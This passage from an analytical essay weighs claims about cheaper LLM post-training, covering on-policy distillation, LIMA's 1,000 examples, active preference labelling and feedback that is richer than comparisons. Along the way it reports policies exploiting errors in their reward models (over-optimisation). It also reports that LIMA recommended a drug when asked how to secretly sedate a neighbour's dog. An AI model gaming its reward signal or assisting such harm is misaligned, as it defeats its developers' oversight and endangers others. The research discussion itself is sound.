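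The smaller model generates the answer, which is the slow part. The teacher then only processes the finished answer in a single forward pass.

The most cited figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. Six smaller models skipped most of these stages. They trained first on a larger model's answers and then by on-policy distillation, with either the 32-billion or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the developers also tried reinforcement learning instead of on-policy distillation. The table shows accuracy on AIME'24, a competition maths exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

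| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than the reinforcement-learning run on both tests with a tenth of the GPU-hours, so it needs at most a tenth of the GPU-hours to match that run's quality. The size of its 6.8-point lead on AIME'24 is uncertain, because the exam has only 30 questions and the lead amounts to about two of them.

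The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the first step, which both routes share, and all the computation used to make the teacher. Each student like this one saves about 16,000 GPU-hours. If the teacher's own post-training took 100,000 GPU-hours (an invented number), seven students would be needed to save that much. Alibaba wanted the large models anyway, so its developers saved computation from the first student.

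### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with published models and counted FLOP. After supervised training on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then reached the researchers' target of 70% in about 150 steps.

| Route | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP | AIME'24 |
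|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start: 400,000 prompts | $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 60% |
| Continued supervised training, to 2 million prompts | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | About 70%, extrapolated |
| On-policy distillation | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 70% |

The researchers report a ninefold gain if the teacher's written answers are already available, as they were here, and a gain of about thirtyfold if someone has to generate them first. Both figures depend on the result in the middle row, which the researchers did not measure but extrapolated from smaller amounts of data. They acknowledge that the trend might have stalled.

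The gains also apply only to the last ten points. Someone starting from the base model needs the first 400,000 prompts on either route, and including them lowers the gain from 9-fold to about 3.4-fold, or from 30-fold to about 4.4-fold. These lower figures are still large, and they are a better guide to the saving on the whole job.

The FLOP count assumes the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher, but the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter one because it worked slightly better. Alibaba had already made that smaller assistant from the same base model. The experiment therefore recovered the skills of an existing model, which is probably easier than creating a new one.

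The company's largest claim, a 50- to 100-fold gain, comes from a similar situation. The researchers trained a base model on maths with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and it could learn from smaller batches and shorter answers. But the reinforcement-learning run had to come first, so the total compute went up. The researchers see reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a quick way to pass them on once found. On that view, the gain applies only to copying a skill, and discovering it takes as much compute as before.

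### Where distillation fails, and how much of this applies to chat

Other developers, including those of MiMo and GLM-5, have since adopted the method, and researchers have started to study when it fails. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher benchmark score.

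In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), plain on-policy distillation improved a small model on logic puzzles, then collapsed midway through training, and the model never caught up with its teacher. The paper's modified version did not collapse. On AIME'24, it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates, while GRPO reached only 35% after 240.

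The teacher in that last comparison was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 105 GRPO updates on the same kind of task. If every update processed the same number of tokens, those 105 updates took as much compute as about 490 updates of the student. With the teacher's training included, reaching the better score took more compute than the GRPO run.

These tests are mostly about reasoning, where a program can check the answer. There is much less evidence on chat. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Arena-Hard scores for two of the distilled models, 91.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 91.0% for a mixture-of-experts model. The two possible teachers scored 93.8% and 95.6%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the weaker teacher would beat the 14-billion-parameter student only about 58% of the time. So distillation can produce a good chat model, at least as scored by an automatic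 judge. But the report has no Arena-Hard score for the same student trained with RLHF, which is needed to calculate any efficiency gain for chat.

Thinking Machines came closer with an assistant for its own staff. Training Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%. But its score fell from 85% to 79% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the company score to 41%. The researchers call this cheap but give no compute figure, and IFEval does not measure whether people like the answers.

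*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a theoretical study of on-policy distillation, also tests another chat behaviour, refusal. A judge model classifies whether the assistant has explicitly refused a request. Each training run fits on one or two H100s. Refusals are useful to measure but are only a small part of what makes a good assistant.

### The gains side by side

Multiplying these gains together would be a mistake. LoRA's gain of 1.5 shrinks once the work includes generation and scoring, and combining methods can lower quality. In the Thinking Machines maths experiment, the rank-32 adapter was still 6% behind full fine-tuning after on-policy distillation. The baselines also differ, because some methods replace reinforcement learning and others additional supervised training.

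| Comparison | Gain | Unit | Quality level held fixed | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Just under 1.5 | FLOP per pass | Training loss, or maths accuracy in reinforcement learning | Learning-rate search, extra training if the adapter is too small |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | About 7.7 | Memory for weights and optimizer | The same | Memory for the text being processed |
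| QLoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 65 billion parameters | Over 16 | GPU memory | None established at this size | Converting weights between formats |
| DPO instead of default PPO | About 8 | Hours, if on equal hardware | None: DPO scored 1.2 points lower | Making the comparisons |
| DPO instead of large-batch PPO | About 2.4 | Hours, if on equal hardware | Average of 11 benchmarks | Making the comparisons |
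| DPO instead of PPO, either batch size | About 0.6, a loss | Estimated FLOP | Average of 11 benchmarks, with the large batch | Making the comparisons |
| On-policy distillation instead of reinforcement learning, Qwen3 | At least 10 | GPU-hours | AIME'24 and GPQA-Diamond | The teacher, the shared first step |
| On-policy distillation instead of more supervised training | 9 to 30 after the shared start, 3.4 to 4.4 from the base model | FLOP | 70% on AIME'24, extrapolated for the old method | Training the teacher |
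| On-policy distillation instead of repeating a reinforcement-learning run | 50 to 100 | Training compute | The teacher's maths score | The reinforcement-learning run that made the teacher |

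## Checking claims that less human data is enough

People mainly contribute example answers and comparisons to fine-tuning, and researchers have claimed that far fewer of both are needed. The best-known claim about examples is that 1,000 are enough. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a tenfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed and projected that the reduction would grow to a thousandfold with more data.

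### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers. They used no human comparisons of answers and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

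Crowd workers compared the finished model, also called LIMA, with five other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 25 were excellent and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked.

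These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time, which puts it at least 49 rating points ahead.

Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the models' responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A 16-fold increase in examples did not improve the grade. Filtering the training answers for quality and style, while keeping the number of examples at 2,000, raised it by half a point.

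LIMA used far fewer examples than InstructGPT, but about as much text. From the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues report, LIMA's 1,000 answers contain about 685,000 tokens, compared with roughly 620,000 in InstructGPT's human-written answers. The 200 wikiHow articles make up more than half of LIMA's total. LIMA mainly reduced the amount of new writing, since the researchers' own 200 answers total only about 67,000 tokens.

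People had already written the rest for other reasons, and readers had already judged it. From Stack Exchange, the researchers kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, so those 400 answers had at least 4,000 votes behind them. The researchers got the writing and the votes for free, but choosing the examples and keeping the style uniform took effort that they describe as hard to scale up.

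LIMA was also weak where it had few relevant training examples. In ten live conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed. Adding 30 example conversations cut this to 1 failure in 46 and raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues wrote that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product.

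Their human evaluation measured which answers people preferred, and people can prefer wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes a direct test in which researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems, then gave both a set of maths questions. GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers more often, even though many of them were wrong. So 1,000 examples can be enough for a model to learn a style that judges like, as with the imitation models of 2023, but too few for it to reach a given accuracy.

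### Choosing from millions of examples

After LIMA, many researchers looked for automatic ways to pick a small set of good examples from a large collection. Such a method is useful only if it beats picking at random. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that several published methods did not consistently beat random selection when each chose 10,000 examples for an 8-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of their scores fell within the range of scores from five random draws.

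Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, ran a larger test on the data pools used for Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. Several selection methods did worse when choosing from the full Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million examples than from a sample of 200,000, which suggests that they were picking unusual examples.

The exception was RDS+, which needs a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions of the kind the model should handle. It runs those samples and every example in the pool through a language model and compares the model's internal representations of them. It then cycles through the samples repeatedly, each time taking the most similar example still available. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the average covers those two tests and five others.

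| Training examples | Number | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 326,000 | 43.2 | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2's own mix, chosen by people | 326,000 | 54.4 | 22.7 | 49.5 |
| RDS+, using samples like the test questions | 326,000 | 45.6 | 35.2 | 50.9 |
| RDS+, using Arena-Hard prompts as samples | 326,000 | 59.4 | 36.2 | 50.4 |
| RDS+, a separate model for each test | 10,000 each | 53.5 | 33.9 | 50.5 |

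Training on the entire pool gave an average of 50.9, so 326,000 well-chosen examples did as well as 5.8 million, an 18-fold reduction. The reduction in compute is smaller because RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. That takes $2N$ FLOP per token, and the two training passes over the chosen examples take $12N$ per token. If the chosen examples are as long on average as those in the whole pool, selection takes about three times as much compute as the training that follows, and training on everything takes about 4.5 times as much as both steps combined.

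These numbers are weak evidence about human labour, since the pool was free to download and much of it came from older language datasets and other models. They also don't show a clear gain in chat quality. RDS+ beat Tülu 2's mix on average because of its maths score, but its AlpacaEval score was nearly nine points lower. With Arena-Hard prompts as samples, it beat Tülu 2 on both measures. In a later test on the Tülu 3 pool, that version raised the AlpacaEval score from the official mix's 71.9 to 84.5 but cut the average from 73.3 to 67.3. RDS+ selects data similar to the samples the developer gives it, so the choice of test matters even more when someone reports a saving.

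### Why recipes kept growing

Tülu 2 used 326,000 examples in 2023, and Tülu 3 used nearly three times as many a year later, as part of the general growth in recipes that Lambert describes. It seems odd that the most careful open recipes used hundreds of times more than 1,000 examples if 1,000 were enough in 2023.

In the last row of the table, seven models, each trained on 10,000 examples for a single test, averaged almost the same score as one model trained on 326,000. This suggests that much of a large mix serves to cover the range of tasks a single assistant has to handle, including maths, code, conversation and answering in several languages. LIMA's 30 conversations are consistent with this, because the model needed examples to learn a new behaviour but learned it from only a few. The table's comparison probably favours the small sets somewhat, because RDS+ chose them for their similarity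 to the test questions.

So LIMA and the Tülu recipes address different questions. A strong base model needs only 1,000 examples to get most of the way to giving pleasant, well-organised replies to single questions. But developers still found it worthwhile to add hundreds of thousands of examples to reach the wider range and higher accuracy of a 2024 assistant. Ivison and colleagues got better results by selecting more than a million examples than by using either 326,000 or the whole pool.

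None of these studies measured how many *human* examples it takes to reach a fixed level of both preference and accuracy. LIMA's comparison with Alpaca comes closest, because both models started from the same base. But it compares human-written data with machine-written data and measures only preference, so I read it as good evidence for careful selection and weak evidence for any specific reduction in the human data needed.

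### What comparisons buy

Too few comparisons make the reward model less accurate, which makes over-optimisation worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed so many measurements that human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against the smaller models.

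The gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the best possible gain is 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20. A more accurate reward model with $\beta = 0.35$ lets the policy move twice as far in KL divergence, and the best gain rises to 2.24.

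More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the effect of data on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was less regular than the effect of model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In this setup, using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not help.

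Later work has extended the law but mostly kept the simulated judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that output their judgments as text, using a gold model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. The gold model and the smaller ones belong to the same Qwen3 family, and the paper warns that shared biases could explain part of the measured advantage.

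### Collecting comparisons during training

The law also suggests a way to save labels, because new comparisons of the policy's current answers can correct the reward model where the policy is about to exploit it. Developers can collect comparisons on three schedules:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every comparison on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** stops every so often to collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, then trains again on everything so far.
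- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons.

A developer can also choose which answers to compare. One way is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random weights, and ask people about pairs on which the models' predictions differ. Suppose half the models give answer A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and a label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If every model gives it 50%, the average is the same, but the models all predict that people are split on the pair, so a label would provide almost no information.

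Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with Gemini Nano, a small language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 answers and a selection method picked two. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons, simulated a human's choice between the two. The best selection method needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality that randomly chosen pairs gave after 30,000.

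That method was double Thompson sampling. It picks an ensemble member at random, takes the answer that member scores highest, and repeats this until it has a second, different answer, so both answers have some chance of being the best. Another method, infomax, chooses the pair that the ensemble members disagree about most. It started well but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels to determine which of two poor answers was worse.

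The experiment trained a reward model but left the policy, Gemini Nano, unchanged. At the end, the reward model picked the best of 100 answers from Gemini Nano. The tenfold gain therefore applies to training a reward model, and it was unclear whether the gain would carry over to a finished assistant.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) took that step and also trained the policy. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test, including writing, coding, summarisation, maths and science prompts. They simulated human choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

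Each round of the new method works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one shared reward model, predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt. The method selects the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. The simulator chooses the better answer in each selected pair.
4. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the 64 choices.
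5. The policy trains on the selected pairs and on the answers that the reward model now scores highest and lowest. It then does the same with 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts, which need no labels.

The disagreement rule avoids pairs of answers that mean the same thing. In one example from the paper, the model was asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, and it produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between those two provides no useful feedback. The rule selected a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral".

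This is the infomax rule that fell behind in 2024. It probably succeeded here because the candidates came from the improving policy instead of a fixed model, so even the uncertain answers kept improving.

Earlier online methods had a tendency to collapse partway through training. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the signal that tells the policy how much to raise or lower the probability of an answer $y$ after comparing it with $y'$:

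$$s = P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without the small positive constant $\epsilon$, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3, and its opponent gets −0.3. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, a value invented for this example, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. Training therefore raises the probability of good answers slightly more strongly than it lowers that of bad ones. The researchers call this an affirmative nudge and do not explain in detail why it works. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of many answers shifts it towards text that the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. Other researchers have found a similar fix useful, as described below.

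The finished policies answered the 1,000 test prompts, and the simulator estimated how often people would prefer each answer to the starting model's. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction in data. According to the researchers, earlier work on active selection achieved two- to fivefold gains on narrower sets of prompts.

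Part of the gain comes from the update schedule, since online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF. Periodic RLHF did too, but it was no different from offline RLHF at 20,000 choices because it updated its policy only every 25,600.

### The projected thousandfold gain

The researchers also projected that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels. To get this figure, they fitted the following curve to each method's win rate:

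$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between methods. The curve gives a 50% win rate at $n = a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, faster if $b$ is larger.

The gain follows from asking how many offline labels give the same win rate as $n$ labels with the new method. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}} \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

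and dividing by $n$ gives the gain:

$$G(n) = \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n} = \frac{a_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{new}}^{\,r}}\; n^{\,r-1}$$

So the gain grows as a power of $n$, with exponent $r - 1$. The paper's text does not give the fitted constants, but its two headline figures imply a value for $r$. From 20,000 labels to a million is a factor of 50, and the gain rises from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100. So $r - 1 = \log 100 / \log 50 \approx 1.18$, and $r$ is about 2.2. At that value, multiplying the number of labels by 10 would help the new method as much as multiplying it by 150 would help the old one.

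| Ratio of exponents, $r$ | Gain at 20,000 labels | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | About 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 10 | 1,000 |

All four rows are consistent with the tenfold result at 20,000 labels. The slopes of the two curves could distinguish the rows, but the offline curve ends at 200,000 labels. Reaching a billion means extrapolating to 5,000 times that number, and over that range a small error in a shallow slope produces a very large error in the result.

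The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a different law for comparisons collected in advance. If the policy is free to move as far as the data supports, its gain in reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the law explained 97–99% of the variation.

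Applying that shape to both methods, with a larger constant for the new one, gives a much lower projection. If the constants are set so that 20,000 new labels match 200,000 offline ones, a million new labels equal about 25 million offline ones, a 25-fold gain. Aouad and colleagues also include a factor for how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt, and if that is one part in a thousand, the gain is about 200-fold. Their proof assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose the next pair, so the new method could in principle improve faster. Still, two reasonable curves through the same point give gains that differ by a factor of between 5 and 40, so the thousandfold figure is best treated as a guess.

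A cheaper experiment could narrow the range by measuring how many labels offline RLHF needs to match the new method at 50,000. It should need about 1.5 million if $r$ is 2.18 and about 800,000 if $r$ is 1.5. Simulated labels require only compute, so a large laboratory could run this experiment without hiring anyone.

### Whether more data still helps

The projection assumes that offline RLHF keeps improving slowly as labels accumulate. Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) for the view that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains. The experimental results in *Does RLHF Scale?* are more mixed.

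Hou and colleagues trained assistants from the GLM family, mainly with 9 billion parameters, and varied one factor at a time. When they gave the policy more than 200,000 training prompts, its results on maths and coding improved quickly and then levelled off, while its reward kept rising. But those prompts needed no new labels, because a fixed reward model scored the answers. The plateau is evidence that more policy training helps little, and fits what Gao and colleagues found about optimising against an imperfect reward model.

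On a set of 11,000 maths questions, the reward model did get better at picking correct answers as the researchers added questions or solutions to its training data, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The labels in this data recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to human preferences about chat. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, a larger reward model led to a worse policy, perhaps because the larger reward model had learned the noise in the preference labels.

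*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes the problem to policy training. It identifies two bottlenecks when developers add prompts: the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and its answers become less varied. It proposes harder prompts and an early focus on maths and coding. Both remedies require better use of prompts rather than more labels.

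Hou and colleagues also encountered instability, and reduced it by shrinking negative rewards while leaving positive ones unchanged. Their fix resembles the affirmative nudge, which makes it more believable that the nudge addresses a general problem.

Their results on model size are less encouraging for applying the tenfold gain to leading models. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4 points on reasoning tests and a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. Asghari and colleagues tested only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, so the label savings could be greater or smaller on a large model.

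### From simulated choices to real annotators

The biggest uncertainty about the tenfold gain comes from the simulator, because the same reward model supplied the preference labels for training and scored the final test. A method that learns the simulator's preferences from fewer labels would also learn its mistakes from fewer labels, and both would raise the test score. The paper reports win rates and a few sample answers, but no separate measure of accuracy.

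The simulator's choices are at least noisy, like people's. It draws each one at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes picks the answer it scores lower. When a simulator of this kind judged the same pair twice in the 2024 study, its two choices matched only 62% of the time, below the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, so the savings in that study did not depend on unusually clean labels. But real annotators also get tired, misread answers and differ from each other systematically, and they may take longer to judge the pairs that an ensemble finds most informative. If those pairs take twice as long, a tenfold reduction in comparisons becomes a fivefold reduction in hours.

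Using human annotators would also slow down training. At 64 choices per round, 20,000 choices take 313 rounds, and training has to pause for the labels each time. Weekly deliveries from a vendor would be far too slow, so a developer would need annotators on call, or a version of the method that works with larger batches that arrive later.

At the point where the two methods match, the new method's saving in labels probably does not require more compute overall. The new method generates 32 answers for every label, 16 to the labelled prompt and 16 to another prompt. Offline RLHF, as the paper describes it, generates about four, two for the comparison and two for training the policy. Where the methods match, the totals are 640,000 answers for the new method and 800,000 for offline RLHF. Both methods also use compute for scoring and training.

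Independent researchers would find the result hard to reproduce exactly. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail for that, and their prompts come from an internal Google collection. They also developed all four algorithms themselves by trial and error, so a better-tuned offline baseline might narrow the gap.

A convincing test with people would use one group of annotators to provide the preference labels for training and another to judge the finished assistants, and would also measure the assistants' accuracy. It would record how many hours the annotators worked as well as how many comparisons they made. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per label, 20,000 online labels would cost about $13,000 and 200,000 offline labels about $134,000, both much less than Lambert's price for a small preference-data contract.

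## Checking claims that richer feedback teaches more

Choosing pairs carefully makes each comparison more useful, but the annotator still reports only which answer is better. Suppose a 400-token answer about a medicine contains one 20-token sentence with the wrong dose, and an annotator rejects the answer for that reason. The comparison does not record where the error was or why it mattered. If the answer scores low, GRPO gives all 400 tokens the same penalty, although 95% of them were fine.

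With enough comparisons, training can still recover, because the harmless sentences also appear in winning answers and their rewards and penalties roughly cancel out. Richer feedback, such as marking the faulty sentence or writing "the dose is ten times too high", might make those extra comparisons unnecessary. Researchers have used such feedback to reward parts of an answer separately, to produce corrected answers for training, and to train models that write criticism. Since early 2026, they have also trained models to match the predictions they make when shown the criticism.

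### Marked passages

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested whether the location of a reward matters. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the source of feedback. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole text, $1 - T_L$, where $T_L$ is the toxicity score after the last sentence. The other received $T_{j-1} - T_j$ after each sentence $j$, so a sentence that made the text more toxic got a negative reward. These rewards add up to

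$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} (T_{j-1} - T_j) = T_0 - T_L,$$

which differs from the single reward only by a constant. Both versions therefore had the same information about the finished text, but the second also had information about which sentence caused the problem. Its toxicity score fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the version with one reward and 0.192 for the original model. The toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, though the classifier had to run more often.

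Their second experiment used human feedback. The model had to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, which is closer to reading comprehension than to chat. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples, then collected feedback on its answers to about 2,800 more questions. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, marked false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information.

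Three reward models learned to detect these errors. During PPO, the policy received a reward for relevance after each clause, one for accuracy after each sentence and one for completeness at the end. For comparison, an ordinary reward model learned from the preferences of the same group of workers, who compared four answers to each question, or six pairs.

Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question, so the two models were trained with nearly equal annotator time, roughly 280 hours each. Raters compared the models on 200 test questions. They preferred the model trained on marked passages 30.5% of the time and the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the model trained on marked passages had a win rate of 53%. But the 95% interval around its six-point lead is about plus or minus 10 points, so the overall result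 is compatible with no difference.

The evidence is stronger for specific errors. Raters found the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a ten-point lead with an interval of about seven points either way. The model also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. However, Wu and colleagues measured these errors using the same instructions and workers that supplied the fine-grained training data. This favours the fine-grained model, just as a test of overall preference favours the model trained on preferences.

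The choice of error categories also affects what the model learns. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. When they removed the accuracy reward instead, it gave short answers and made things up. A chat assistant gets a much wider range of requests, and someone would have to decide which errors to mark for each kind of request.

### Written criticism of summaries

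In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested written criticism, which does not need fixed categories, on summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT summarised 100 posts, and the researchers criticised each summary. InstructGPT then used each criticism to write 20 revisions, and the researchers kept the one whose text was most similar to the criticism. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

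Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so the gain from feedback could be noise. The experiment did not include a model trained on comparisons.

The method also needed a model that could follow criticism. When asked to remove specified offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right text 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the next largest version. Today's small models follow instructions far better, so these early experiments may understate how much a current model could learn from criticism.

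The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used professional annotators and up to 5,000 posts. For each post, the same annotator compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal one. Readers can therefore compare different kinds of human feedback on the same posts, although the comparison doesn't equalise the time annotators spent on each kind.

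| Training method, with 5,000 posts | Win rate against newly written human summaries |
|---|---|
| No further training (OpenAI's instruction-tuned model) | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on that model's first drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions made with criticism | 31.3% |
| Criticism and comparisons together, best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Training on criticism worked slightly better than training on example answers, by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.7 on each score. Comparisons worked better than either. At all three dataset sizes tested, a reward model trained on comparisons, choosing the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, beat every model that was only fine-tuned. This test somewhat favored the reward model, because the fine-tuned models wrote only one summary per post. Combining criticism and comparisons worked best,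 which suggests that models learn partly different things from each, but the researchers measured the combination's win rate in a separate evaluation.

The promising result from 100 examples also failed to replicate. With 100 pieces of criticism from the professional annotators, the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction-tuned model it was meant to improve on. Scheurer and colleagues think this happened because their own comments in 2022 had often described what the revised summary should contain, whereas the annotators' comments were more varied.

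Another test in the same paper measured how much of the improvement came from human criticism. Evaluators preferred revised summaries to first drafts 63.9% of the time when the model had seen human criticism, and 59.4% of the time when it had only been asked to improve its draft. So about two-thirds of the gain over an even split required no human comment. Any claim that written feedback helps needs this control, particularly now that models are better at revising their own work.

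### Comments and edits in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a rare case of detailed human feedback on chat. The earlier sets include ratings of attributes such as correctness and coherence. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued that such ratings are often too coarse, since a low correctness score does not show where the mistake is in a long answer. They collected written comments and edits instead.

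The prompts came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and a range of other models generated the answers. More than 7,000 annotators took part. Three to five of them commented on each answer, each writing 50 to 250 words. They could check facts online but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three comments whose overall ratings agreed most, and dropped prompts where those three ratings still differed too much. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to address the comments.

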